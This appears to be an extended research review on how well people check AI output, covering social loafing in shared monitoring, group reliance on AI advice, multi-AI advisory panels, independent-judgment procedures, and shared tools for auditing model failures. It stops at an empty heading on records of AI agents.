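*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two experiments that tested whether people make less effort when they share the job of monitoring. Participants did several tasks at once, one of which was to cross-check an automated system. Some worked alone, while others shared the cross-checking with a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated. Those with a partner made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' findings, the pairs did no better than one person.

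Another group shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so as pairs they had an advantage over one person. This is good evidence of social loafing, because these participants also had a partner, so having a partner can't by itself explain the loss. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, who reviewed the research on loafing in 1993, argue that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect that effort to affect a result they care about. When one careful person is enough to catch a failure, a second person can easily feel that their own effort is unnecessary.

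Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found the same pattern among 46 participants. Those who shared the task checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller when participants expected individual feedback.

It may seem obvious that a 25% loss would wipe out the benefit of a second person, but usually it would not. Suppose one person working alone finds a share *p* of the failures. Each partner then finds 0.75*p*. If the partners' misses are unrelated, the pair finds

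1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)² = 1.5*p* − 0.5625*p*²

This equals *p*, the result of one person alone, when *p* is 0.5 / 0.5625, or about 89%.

| One person alone finds | Each partner finds | The pair finds, if their misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 61% |
| 70% | 53% | 77% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% |

Two people who both loaf find fewer failures than one person working alone if that person would find 95% of them, because little is left for a partner to find, but they find more if that person would find only half. If Cymek's lone participants found less than about 89% of the failures, loafing alone cannot have cancelled the pairs' gain, and the partners must also have tended to miss the same failures. If a lone person finds 80%, the formula for correlated misses gives a correlation of about 0.17 as enough, together with loafing, to cancel the gain. Alternatively,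 the pairs may have had a small advantage that the experiments were too small to confirm.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an earlier experiment on almost the same task, in which 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies, changed the coolant, and monitored an automated controller that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings. Partners sat at neighbouring desks with a wall between them and were not supposed to talk. The experimenters told them that if either of them detected an error, the trial would count as correct for both.

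The controller never failed, so the results count checks, not failures found. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112, or 78%. Each partner checked 85, or 59%, again a loss of 25%. At least one member of the pair checked 125, or 87%. If lone participants in the 2018 experiments found failures at about the rate these participants checked for them, they were well below the break-even point of 89%.

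The 2016 figures can also be used to test whether partners skipped the same diagnoses. If their choices had been unrelated, a pair would have covered about 119 or 120 of the 144. The actual pairs covered slightly more, so overlap does not seem to have been the problem. If each partner had checked as many diagnoses as a lone participant, the pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore deprived the pairs of roughly half of the 25 extra checks that a second person could have contributed.

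Cymek, Jahn and Manzey go further and suggest that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person, since the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. With so few participants, though, the result fits a halved gain as well as it fits no gain. The trend over time supports their view. Much of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked a little more with practice, while those with partners checked a little less. The experiment lasted only 48 minutes, and reviewers who spend a week on an AI's analysis have far longer to get used to relying on each other.

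Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that each extra person lowers individual reliability by about 15%. On that assumption, a crew of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but adding more people would reduce the crew's reliability, eventually below that of a single operator.

### Checking after somebody else

In many organisations the second person checks after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this arrangement with people who inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to the summary in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023), when the second inspectors could see that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

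The loss does not always occur. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, a dissertation on how inspectors look for flaws in safety-critical components, Bertović (2016) expected both people in such a sequence to make less effort. Inspectors who believed that somebody would repeat their work tried as hard as those who worked alone, and second inspectors who had been told that their predecessor was more experienced did better. Bertović suggests that people sometimes work harder to make up for a colleague, but also that the method may have had weaknesses. The results may also differ because Cymek and Manzey's participants watched a colleague get nearly everything right, while Bertović's were only told about a colleague's experience.

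Hospitals have tried to solve the problem by requiring an independent second check, but staff seldom do it independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of how nurses check medicines, cites observations by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Because so few checks were independent, the hospitals' records are of little use for estimating how many errors independent checking would catch.

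The review recommends that the second nurse start from the doctor's original order, compare it with the prepared dose, and only then look at the first nurse's check. AI reviewers take the same precaution when they record their own judgment before seeing a colleague's. Checking independently takes longer than confirming what the first person wrote, which may be why nurses rarely do it.

### A robot that was nearly always right

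A person who reviews AI output is also second in a sequence, because the machine has already done the work. *Lean back or lean in?* tested this with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected each board first, and they saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. (The robot only went through the motions.)

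The pictures were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the experimenters could measure how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working with the robot found 3.3.

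Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board and spent the same time on it. They rated their own effort similarly, and both thought they had done well. The students with the robot seem to have kept moving the mouse over the boards while paying less attention to what they saw. *Lean back or lean in?* compares this with a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter and colleagues, in which most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's current mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong.

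The statistical evidence is modest, since the reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The loss was also limited to the few defects the robot had missed. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects in the session, so a student who kept all its marks and found another 3.3 defects would have reached 98%, while students working alone found about 80%. As in Skitka's first experiment, the automated aid improved the overall result but made its own mistakes harder to catch.

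For teams that use a shared workspace, the finding makes a log of who has opened which page a weaker safeguard. The log can show that nobody opened the flow table, but a reviewer can scroll through the whole table at a normal pace and in good faith without noticing that the floods it lists are too small for the river.

### Nine studies of double-checking

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies outside healthcare that measured whether two people detect more errors than one. A search of six databases found only nine, most of fair quality. Two were on aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not do better than one in any of the nine studies.

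The agreement among the nine experiments is striking, given that airlines and factories have used the practice for decades. However, counting the studies that found no significant difference is a poor way to measure the size of the difference, because nine small experiments could each miss a moderate benefit, just as the 2016 chemical-plant experiment could not confirm a lead of 13 checks. The review still makes it hard to believe that a second checker routinely comes close to the one-in-a-hundred failure rate calculated for spare pumps.

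### From gauges to long documents

In most of these experiments, participants only had to notice when a needle was in the red zone, and the gauges were always accurate. The flow table in the dam analysis, by contrast, can look normal even to an attentive reader who doesn't know the river. This difference makes a second person more useful in some ways and less useful in others.

Two students with the same five minutes of practice can offer each other only a second check, so the experiments probably understate the benefit of pairing people with different expertise, such as a hydrologist and a dam engineer. They may also understate the temptation to leave checks to a partner. Checking a reaction chamber took two clicks, and participants with a partner still skipped about four in ten checks. Finding and working through a river's gauge records could take an afternoon, so a reviewer who believes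 a colleague has already done it has a much stronger reason to skip it.

Partners at the chemical plant also could not see or discuss each other's work. This helped isolate loafing, but it means the experiment can't show how doubts and approvals spread through a shared workspace.

An experiment on criminal-justice decisions came closer to the judgements reviewers make. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, gave 239 people advice from an AI. In some conditions, the AI first made a run of correct decisions to encourage participants to stop thinking for themselves, and in some, another person had to validate the decision. Neither explanations from the AI nor the human approver usually changed overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only explanations were better at overriding it, and those lulled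 by the run of correct decisions did badly. A good record thus seems to make people less critical of a machine's judgements as well as its readings. However, the experiment did not have two people examine the same evidence and pool their findings.

Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy, but it is harder to give in an AI review than in a laboratory. Cymek knew where every failure was, whereas nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real 200-page analysis, so a manager can't tell a reviewer what share of them they found. Recording who made each comment, as code-review tools do, shows who raised problems but not which problems they overlooked.

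A manager could get around this by planting a few known errors in the reviewers' copy, telling them beforehand, and privately telling each reviewer how many they caught. In Cymek's experiments, the expectation of feedback kept people checking, so occasional tests might be enough. None of these experiments tried the method on documents, and it has risks. Reviewers might learn to look for the kind of error that managers plant, and someone has to remove every planted error before the analysis reaches the people who will act on it.

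## Experiments with groups advised by an AI

The partners in the simulated chemical plant could not talk to each other, but people who review an AI's work usually can. Discussion might help them notice when the AI is wrong, or it might lead them to give the AI's answer more weight than any of them would have alone. Two experiments compared groups with individuals and got opposite results.

### Predicting who will reoffend

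In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people online and asked them to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and earlier crimes, along with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several American states have used. The defendants were real people from Florida, so the experimenters knew who had reoffended.

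Participants practised on eight defendants and learned the true outcome after each one. COMPAS was right about five of the eight. They then judged six more defendants and earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Ninety-three people worked alone. The others worked in 92 groups, whose members discussed each defendant in an anonymous chat room until they all chose the same answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
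|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Correct final answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in reliance were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Groups accepted more of the right advice and more of the wrong advice. The two effects nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool, or 56.7%. Groups did 13 percentage points better when it was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong, which gives a net gain of

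0.567 × 13 − 0.433 × 15 ≈ 0.9 points

The AI systems that organisations use are often more accurate than COMPAS was here. If COMPAS had been right nine times in ten and everyone had behaved the same way, groups would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than individuals, but they would still have accepted more of its errors.

The groups may have followed COMPAS so often because a bot repeated the program's prediction in the first message of every chat. In the chat logs, many groups started their discussion from the prediction. One member opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." Others cited it to support their own view or reposted it during the discussion.

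Groups also used the prediction to break ties. In one chat, one participant thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first participant replied that they were unsure and would go along with the others.

The reliance figures fit this kind of tie-breaking. If three people each followed wrong advice 53% of the time, independently of one another, all three would accept it in 15% of cases, all three would reject it in 10%, and they would be divided in the other 75%. If they settled divided cases by majority vote, they would follow the wrong advice about 55% of the time. To reach 68%, they would have to settle 71% of the divided cases in the AI's favour. The same calculation for right advice gives 73%. In pairs, both figures would be about 80%. The calculation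 is rough because it treats all defendants as equally hard to judge, but it suggests that when members disagreed, groups sided with the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

Some groups did overrule the AI. In one, a member thought a case "could go either way" and noted that the AI predicted another crime. A second member disagreed with the AI because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the rest of the group then agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups reject the AI when one member confidently disagrees with it, and accept it when everyone is unsure. Groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 versus 3.81 out of 5).

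Groups' accuracy also varied less with the defendant's race. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other fairness measures.

In an exploratory analysis, Chiang and colleagues picked out the 13 groups whose members had differed most in how they weighed race and the seriousness of the charge before the experiment. These groups followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but they were no more accurate and no better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

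The experiment has several weaknesses. Each group was meant to have three members, but 43 of the 92 had only two, because a member dropped out or was removed for inactivity. Every disagreement in a pair is a tie, which may have increased reliance on the AI. The experimenters also moved 22 people from the group condition to the individual one because no partners had turned up within five minutes. Finally, all the participants were laypeople doing a task they were bad at. In a pilot study without AI advice, people were right only 47.5% of the time, so the participants had good reason to rely on the AI.

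### Solving logic puzzles

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 logic puzzles, each with four possible answers. Some students worked alone and others in teams of four that met in person. The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had written beforehand, 13 right and six wrong. They made the first nine answers right so that participants would trust the AI before it made a mistake.

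Everyone first had one minute to answer each puzzle privately. They then had two more minutes, which the three arrangements used differently.

| Arrangement | After the private answer | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Two minutes with the AI's advice | 69.14% |
| AI-first team | Two minutes to discuss the puzzle and the AI's advice | 78.95% |
| Discussion-first team | One minute to discuss and give a joint answer, then one minute with the AI's advice | 75% |

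The AI on its own scored 68.42%, so individuals did barely better than if they had copied its answers. Both kinds of team scored higher than the AI, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Natali and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the cases in which people were right at first, received wrong advice and ended up wrong. Teams did this less often than individuals, the opposite of what the reoffending experiment would suggest. But the paper shows this difference only in a chart, without numbers, and it must rest on few cases. The paper describes six teams, but its statistical tests fit seven, three AI-first and four discussion-first. Seven teams received wrong advice 42 times in all, and they were right at first on only about half of the puzzles, so perhaps 20 of those cases could have shown automation bias.

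The experiment also can't show whether a team should see the AI's advice before or after its discussion. The AI-first teams finished about four percentage points ahead, or roughly two answers in 57. But they had started with about 58% of their combined private answers right, compared with 50% for the discussion-first teams, so the discussion-first teams improved more. Over 19 puzzles, luck alone would make a team's score vary by about ten points either way, so detecting a true difference of four points would take around 100 teams of each kind. Experiments of that size are possible. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 281 five-person groups to compare ways of using a language model as a discussion facilitator on a hidden-profile task.

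Another problem is that AI-first teams had two minutes to consider the advice, while discussion-first teams had one. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion made teams cling to their joint answer and dismiss the AI, which they link to groupthink, but the discussion-first teams may just have run out of time.

The discussion-first teams do allow a comparison with a nominal group. When the researchers combined the members' private answers and weighted them by confidence, the four teams had 38 errors in 76 answers. A minute of discussion did slightly better, with 32 errors, and after the AI's advice the number fell to about 19. Natali and colleagues conclude that talking with peers improves people's performance the most, but here the larger improvement came in the minute after the advice. That minute included more discussion, so the advice may not account for all of the improvement.

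### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the experiments counted different cases. Chiang and colleagues included every case in which the AI was wrong, while Natali and colleagues included only those in which the team had been right at first. Groups could therefore do badly on one measure and well on the other.

The tasks also differ in whether a correct answer can be demonstrated, which probably matters more. A student who solves a logic puzzle can take the others through the solution, and they can check each step. Nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend, so a divided group has little to check and must settle the matter some other way. Both kinds of question come up in the dam review. If the hydrologist finds that the flows are in the wrong unit, she can prove it with the gauge records. But if the reviewers disagree about whether a landslide is a more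 serious risk than an earthquake, they may be tempted to adopt the AI's ranking.

The private first answer may have helped too, because it gave Natali's students a view of their own before the AI could influence them. But the students who worked alone also wrote one down, so this step can explain why teams did better only if it helps teams more, for example by showing members that they disagree. Face-to-face conversation may also have made it easier to go through an argument. In the anonymous chat room, people had to type everything, and agreeing with the machine was a quick way to finish.

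The AI's accuracy is a less likely explanation. Natali's AI was right more often than COMPAS and began with nine correct answers in a row, whereas Chiang's participants had seen COMPAS fail during practice. If groups followed an AI because of its good record, Natali's teams should have complied more than Chiang's groups. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so choosing between the explanations is still a matter of judgment.

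### Teachers who shared a vote with an AI

Few of the people in these experiments knew much about the task. An exception is *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), in which 20 English teachers in China ranked school essays in committees of two teachers and an AI. The AI had the same right to speak and vote as the teachers. A trained model supplied its scores and reasons, and a hidden operator followed strict rules to decide when it spoke.

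The committees used a procedure called the nominal group technique, which combines separate work with discussion:

1. Each member spends 15 minutes reading three essays, scores them and ranks them without talking to the others.
2. The members take turns, in random order, to present their rankings and reasons.
3. They spend 15 minutes asking one another about anything unclear and about differences between their scores.
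4. Each member votes separately, and the majority decides.

In pilot tests, participants complained that the AI sounded aggressive and presented its view like a "reference answer". The researchers changed it to sound unsure when the model's confidence was low. The teachers in the main study valued its opinion and thought it could make the result more objective, but it remained a secondary member of the committee. It could not respond to their arguments or keep up with the discussion.

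This was a qualitative study, so it can't show how often such committees catch an AI's mistakes. It suggests that an AI has less influence when experts have formed their own opinions and the AI can't answer their objections. Current language models can follow a discussion and answer objections, so the second limit has largely disappeared.

### Should an employment agency use this algorithm?

Groups may also have to decide whether an organisation should use an AI system at all. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) put this question to 43 people with no technical background, 31 of them in eight groups and 12 on their own. Participants considered a real system that an Austrian company had built to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The public employment agency put it on hold in 2021 over privacy objections, before it went into use.

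Participants could consult 36 printed cards that explained the system's data, calculations, use and political background. They used the cards to answer four questions about a fictional jobseeker called Harald, such as which category the system would put him in. Participants who worked alone got about 3.2 of the four right on average, compared with 2.2 for group members. Many of those who worked alone calculated Harald's score exactly, while every group only estimated it.

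Individuals also had 20 minutes to answer the questions, while groups had 15, so the groups' lower scores are not clear evidence that discussion hurt performance. The quality of collaboration varied widely. In one group of five job counsellors and trainers who knew and trusted one another, every member answered every question correctly. In two groups made up mostly of jobseekers, people became discouraged and gave up on the cards. Some participants who had worked alone said they missed hearing other people's views.

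Seven of the eight groups voted against using the system. The eighth, a group of four retired volunteers, voted for it, although three of them had opposed it in an anonymous ballot before the discussion. The fourth argued that a flawed system was still better than a counsellor who dislikes you. Another member said that AI was coming whether people liked it or not. One then agreed to vote yes "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution". The last member voted yes while still leaning towards no.

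Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink. The members gave up their objections for the sake of agreement, but they were openly uncertain and knew they didn't all agree. They also felt that the decision didn't affect them, because they had retired. In terms of the dam example, it looks like the members kept quiet because they wanted to agree. Yet in a second anonymous ballot after the discussion, all four voted yes, including the member who had just leaned towards no. The objections were on record only because the researchers had also asked for votes beforehand.

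In another group, three of the four members changed their votes in the opposite direction. One of them had read the cards on how the system weighs its data and was shocked to find that it favoured men over women and counted caring duties only against women. The retired volunteers had looked mainly at the cards about data and paid little attention to the weights. The votes alone don't show this difference in evidence, because in both groups three people moved to join a fourth.

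### Software as devil's advocate

Schmude and colleagues suggest that the retired volunteers might have benefited from someone arguing the opposing side. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that asking a member to play devil's advocate encourages discussion, but the role lacks authenticity and can damage that person's acceptance in the group. A language model does not run that risk. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed giving the role to a language model in groups that already have an AI adviser. The 2025 study does the same for groups in which some members have more power than others, and examines whether people feel safe, voice their opinions and are satisfied.

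An AI devil's advocate has the same weakness that Nemeth found in role-played dissent, because everybody knows that a program told to object would have objected to anything. If it objects to every claim, it also doesn't help the group find the wrong ones. And if it runs on the same model that wrote the analysis, it may miss the same errors.

An AI that responds to actual disagreements may be more useful. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built one that finds the points on which it and a user differ, discusses the evidence for each, and can change its own recommendation. People who used it to predict university admissions were more accurate and relied on the AI more appropriately than people whose AI only explained its advice. All participants worked alone, on cases the researchers had chosen because both people and the AI found them difficult.

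### Panels of AI advisers

Another way to introduce disagreement is to ask several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with 260 online workers in Japan. Each worker made 50 predictions of one kind: whether somebody earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Every AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases.

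Three advisers were better than one for predicting income (73.7% of final answers were right, compared with 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68%, compared with 64%). They made no significant difference for predicting reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs had made their mistakes independently, the majority answer of three would have been right 78% of the time, and that of five 84%. But all of them had learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many errors.

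What the advisers agreed on mattered more than how many there were. The table covers people whose first answer was right but who then found that most of their three AI advisers disagreed with it. It gives the share who kept that answer.

| Task | All three AIs were wrong | Two were wrong and one dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Others treated the advice as a vote and sided with the majority. *AI, Take the Wheel* found a similar effect in human teams.

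The benefit of a dissenter was less clear with five advisers. When one of the five disagreed, the share of final answers that matched the majority fell from 94% to 85% for reoffending and from 94% to 79% for dating. For income, the drop from 99% to 90% was not significant. People conformed less, but they did not become significantly better at keeping right answers, and they became worse at accepting good advice about reoffending. When they were wrong and the majority was right, 68% switched if the panel was unanimous, but only 35% if one AI dissented. When the panel split three to two, people lost confidence and the advice did not improve their accuracy.

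Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs disagreed, and the cases that produced disagreement were probably harder. Some of the apparent effect of dissent may therefore come from the difficulty of the cases. In a second study with 88 more people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

If a team uses several AI reviewers, showing only how many approved a claim could create the same pressure as a unanimous panel. Showing the dissenting AI's reason next to the majority's would be safer because people could check it. As with human reviewers, it also matters whether the AIs have different sources.

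### Keeping the judgments apart

A group can also avoid the AI's influence by not seeing its answer until everyone has judged the case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a simple procedure of this kind, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
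3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's advice, and that answer decides.

Berger and colleagues used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided from the recorded answers of every possible pair of unaided people. They compared these decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

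The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled the data. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with an AI that explained its advice, and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

The advantage comes from how each method resolves disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

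| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Right after advice | Right after the tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, was much more likely to side with the AI when it was right, but also more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

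Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that their errors are independent. If *p* is a person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, the tree is right with probability

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap* = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 ≈ 83%

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases in which one of them is wrong and the tiebreaker chooses correctly. If we replace the independent tiebreaker with the rates in the table, the result falls to about 80%, compared with 75% for people who receive advice. This gap is close to the one Berger and colleagues found, but in this example the tree does no better than the AI alone.

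The tree works less well for a team whose job is to find the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong, the tree gives the right answer only if both people independently reject the AI's answer. In the example, this happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, while one unaided person would catch 70% of the errors. In the datasets, when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than unaided people. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

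A team that wants to catch errors could have two people judge every case and investigate whenever either disagrees with the AI. If their errors were independent, they would question 91% of the wrong answers in the example, but also 51% of the right ones. The choice depends on how the burden of an investigation compares with the harm from a missed error. The tree takes much less work, since it needed a second person in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

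The savings let an organisation reserve its best people for the disputed cases. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues sorted people by how well they did without help. The weakest third were 17 points more accurate in a tree with a strong tiebreaker than with AI advice, and even the strongest third gained 5.6 points. With a weak tiebreaker, all three groups did slightly worse than with advice. An organisation that assigned tiebreaking to whoever was free could therefore lose the benefit.

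None of the people in these datasets knew that their answers would go into a tree. In a working team, the first reviewer might try less hard because a colleague will settle any disagreement, and the tiebreaker would know that the AI and a colleague had already disagreed. The tasks also had only two possible answers, and one person could judge each case fairly quickly, which is not true of a 200-page analysis.

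A team could still apply the procedure to the few claims that matter most. The hydrologist could write down whether she expects the spillway to fill at least once in a century before she opens the flood chapter. If she answered yes, she would be contradicting the AI's figure of once in ten thousand years. The engineer would then judge the question from the gauge records without seeing either answer.

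## Design studies of shared tools for inspecting AI models

An AI model produces more output than a team can read, even if its members divide the work. A developer who wants to know when the model fails has to look for patterns in thousands of outputs, often without knowing which patterns to expect. Researchers have built tools that let people share what they notice, but have mostly tested them on people working alone.

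### Failure reports from users

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, and it was right more than 99% of the time. For each photograph it got wrong, paid online workers wrote a sentence about why they thought it had failed. A tool called Deblinder arranges the main words from these reports by meaning, so a developer can see which complaints recur, group them under a hypothesis and test it.

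The test is necessary because the reports describe only failures. Even if 40 of them mention clear frames, the model may be right about almost everyone who wears them, and something else may have caused those 40 mistakes. To find out, the developer can run the model on new photographs of people with clear frames, or darken the frames in an existing photograph and see whether the answer changes.

Ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, tried Deblinder one at a time. Seven suggested thin, clear or missing rims as a cause of failure, five suggested dark lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. Cabrera and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the tool reveals the most common patterns, but the participants did not confirm one another's findings independently, because all ten worked from the same reports. One participant mistook the reports for hypotheses from other developers.

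A retraining test gave stronger evidence that the practitioners had found real weaknesses. The researchers added 673 photographs to the training data, most of them showing clear glasses or covered faces. This improved the model more than adding 644 ordinary photographs did, although the advantage shrank as the training set grew. The test can't show whether the practitioners would have found more weaknesses as a team.

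### Test sets and charts

Before building their next tool, some of the same researchers interviewed 18 practitioners about how they evaluate models. In *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023), they report that 14 had trouble explaining a model's performance to managers and other colleagues. At one company, managers often relied on a single overall score, although clients needed different balances between false alarms and misses. Engineers often kept their analyses in their own scripts, so colleagues couldn't see how a model tended to behave or help explain its errors.

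Twelve participants worked in teams where customer-service staff passed on users' complaints, but engineers struggled to reproduce a fault from a vague description or a single example. One team had set up an internal website where anyone could enter an input and the output they expected. The team then tested each new model on these examples.

Zeno gives teams a shared place for such tests. A user selects a "slice" of the data, such as noisy recordings, and sets a minimum accuracy for it, such as 70%. If a model scores lower, Zeno marks the failure in red. This turns one person's impression into a claim that colleagues can check. However, Zeno only flags failures on slices that somebody thought to test.

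Four practitioners each spent an hour being interviewed and trying Zeno on a model from their own work. One was auditing a model that detects breast cancer in X-ray images with about 80% accuracy. The participant was not a medical expert, so they asked imaging researchers for advice, added the measurements those researchers suggested, and found that the model did worse on dense tissue. The finding depended on both the participant's and the researchers' expertise, but they did not use Zeno together. The case studies had no comparison group and no full list of the models' faults, so they can't show how many faults the participants missed.

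### How one fault travels through WeAudit

In WeAudit, members of the public look for harmful output from an image generator and discuss what they find. Its designers based it partly on Pirolli and Card's loops. For *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students examined the image generator Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes, each working alone, and then had three weeks to use a shared forum if they wished. One student's discovery went through these steps:

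1. The student asked for pictures of "Pakistani people" and at first saw nothing wrong. Beside pictures of "Indian people", however, their quality was clearly worse.
2. The student filed a report. The form asks what the user saw, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Users add tags for the type of harm and the group affected, and can indicate that the problem concerns their own identity. This student wrote that the difference was unfair to "people like me who come from Pakistan".
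3. The report went onto the forum, where other students could read it and add comments.
4. Paid online workers read the report and answered a survey about it, which included whether they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful.

Commenters and verifiers therefore read the reporter's verdict before giving their own. On average, about 80% of the verifiers said they understood why the reporter saw harm. But a person can understand a complaint without agreeing with it, so this figure does not measure how many reports were right. A stricter check would first show verifiers the two sets of pictures without the report and ask how the sets differed.

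The forum brought out some disagreement. When one student reported a difference between "angry person" and "angry women", another replied that the men and women had very similar expressions. But only 17 students commented, and about three quarters of the 164 reports received no comments.

Students could also see which topics other students had reported or neglected. Twelve of the 45 said this encouraged them to look at neglected topics, so seeing other people's work can broaden a search as well as narrow it. Even so, 69% of the tags for affected groups were about race or gender. Every student had this feature, so the study can't show how much it changed what they looked for.

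In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm in a report but most verifiers said they did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the reporters belonged to groups with few members among the verifiers. If so, a majority vote would reject a report because only the reporter had the knowledge to recognise the problem.

### How practitioners settle disagreements

The industry practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed face this problem at work. They have no correct answers to check users' reports against, and an unusual report may be the most valuable. Several said their teams used majority votes, and that the arguments on the forum could add what a vote leaves out. One team was looking for ways to connect users who had filed conflicting reports, to learn why they disagreed.

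Several practitioners wanted to prioritize faults that surprised other users, and one explained that such faults might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues object that this serves the company's interests more than those of the people harmed. Surprise is also a poor measure of harm, because a familiar stereotype may harm people without surprising anyone.

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with eight AI experts and the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot. Authority to make decisions depended on expertise, the task and how confident people were in the AI's output, and often did not follow formal job roles. The first version of the chatbot took its answers from manuals, which often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt it around knowledge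 people had written for it, and gave support staff a way to update topics and log questions the chatbot had failed to resolve.

Some disagreements are about definitions. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the AI research organisation Transluce, notes that people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. Two reviewers may notice the same flattering sentence and still label the conversation differently, and voting again won't help until they agree on what the label means.

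None of these interviews measured which method leads to more correct judgments.

### Records of what AI agents did

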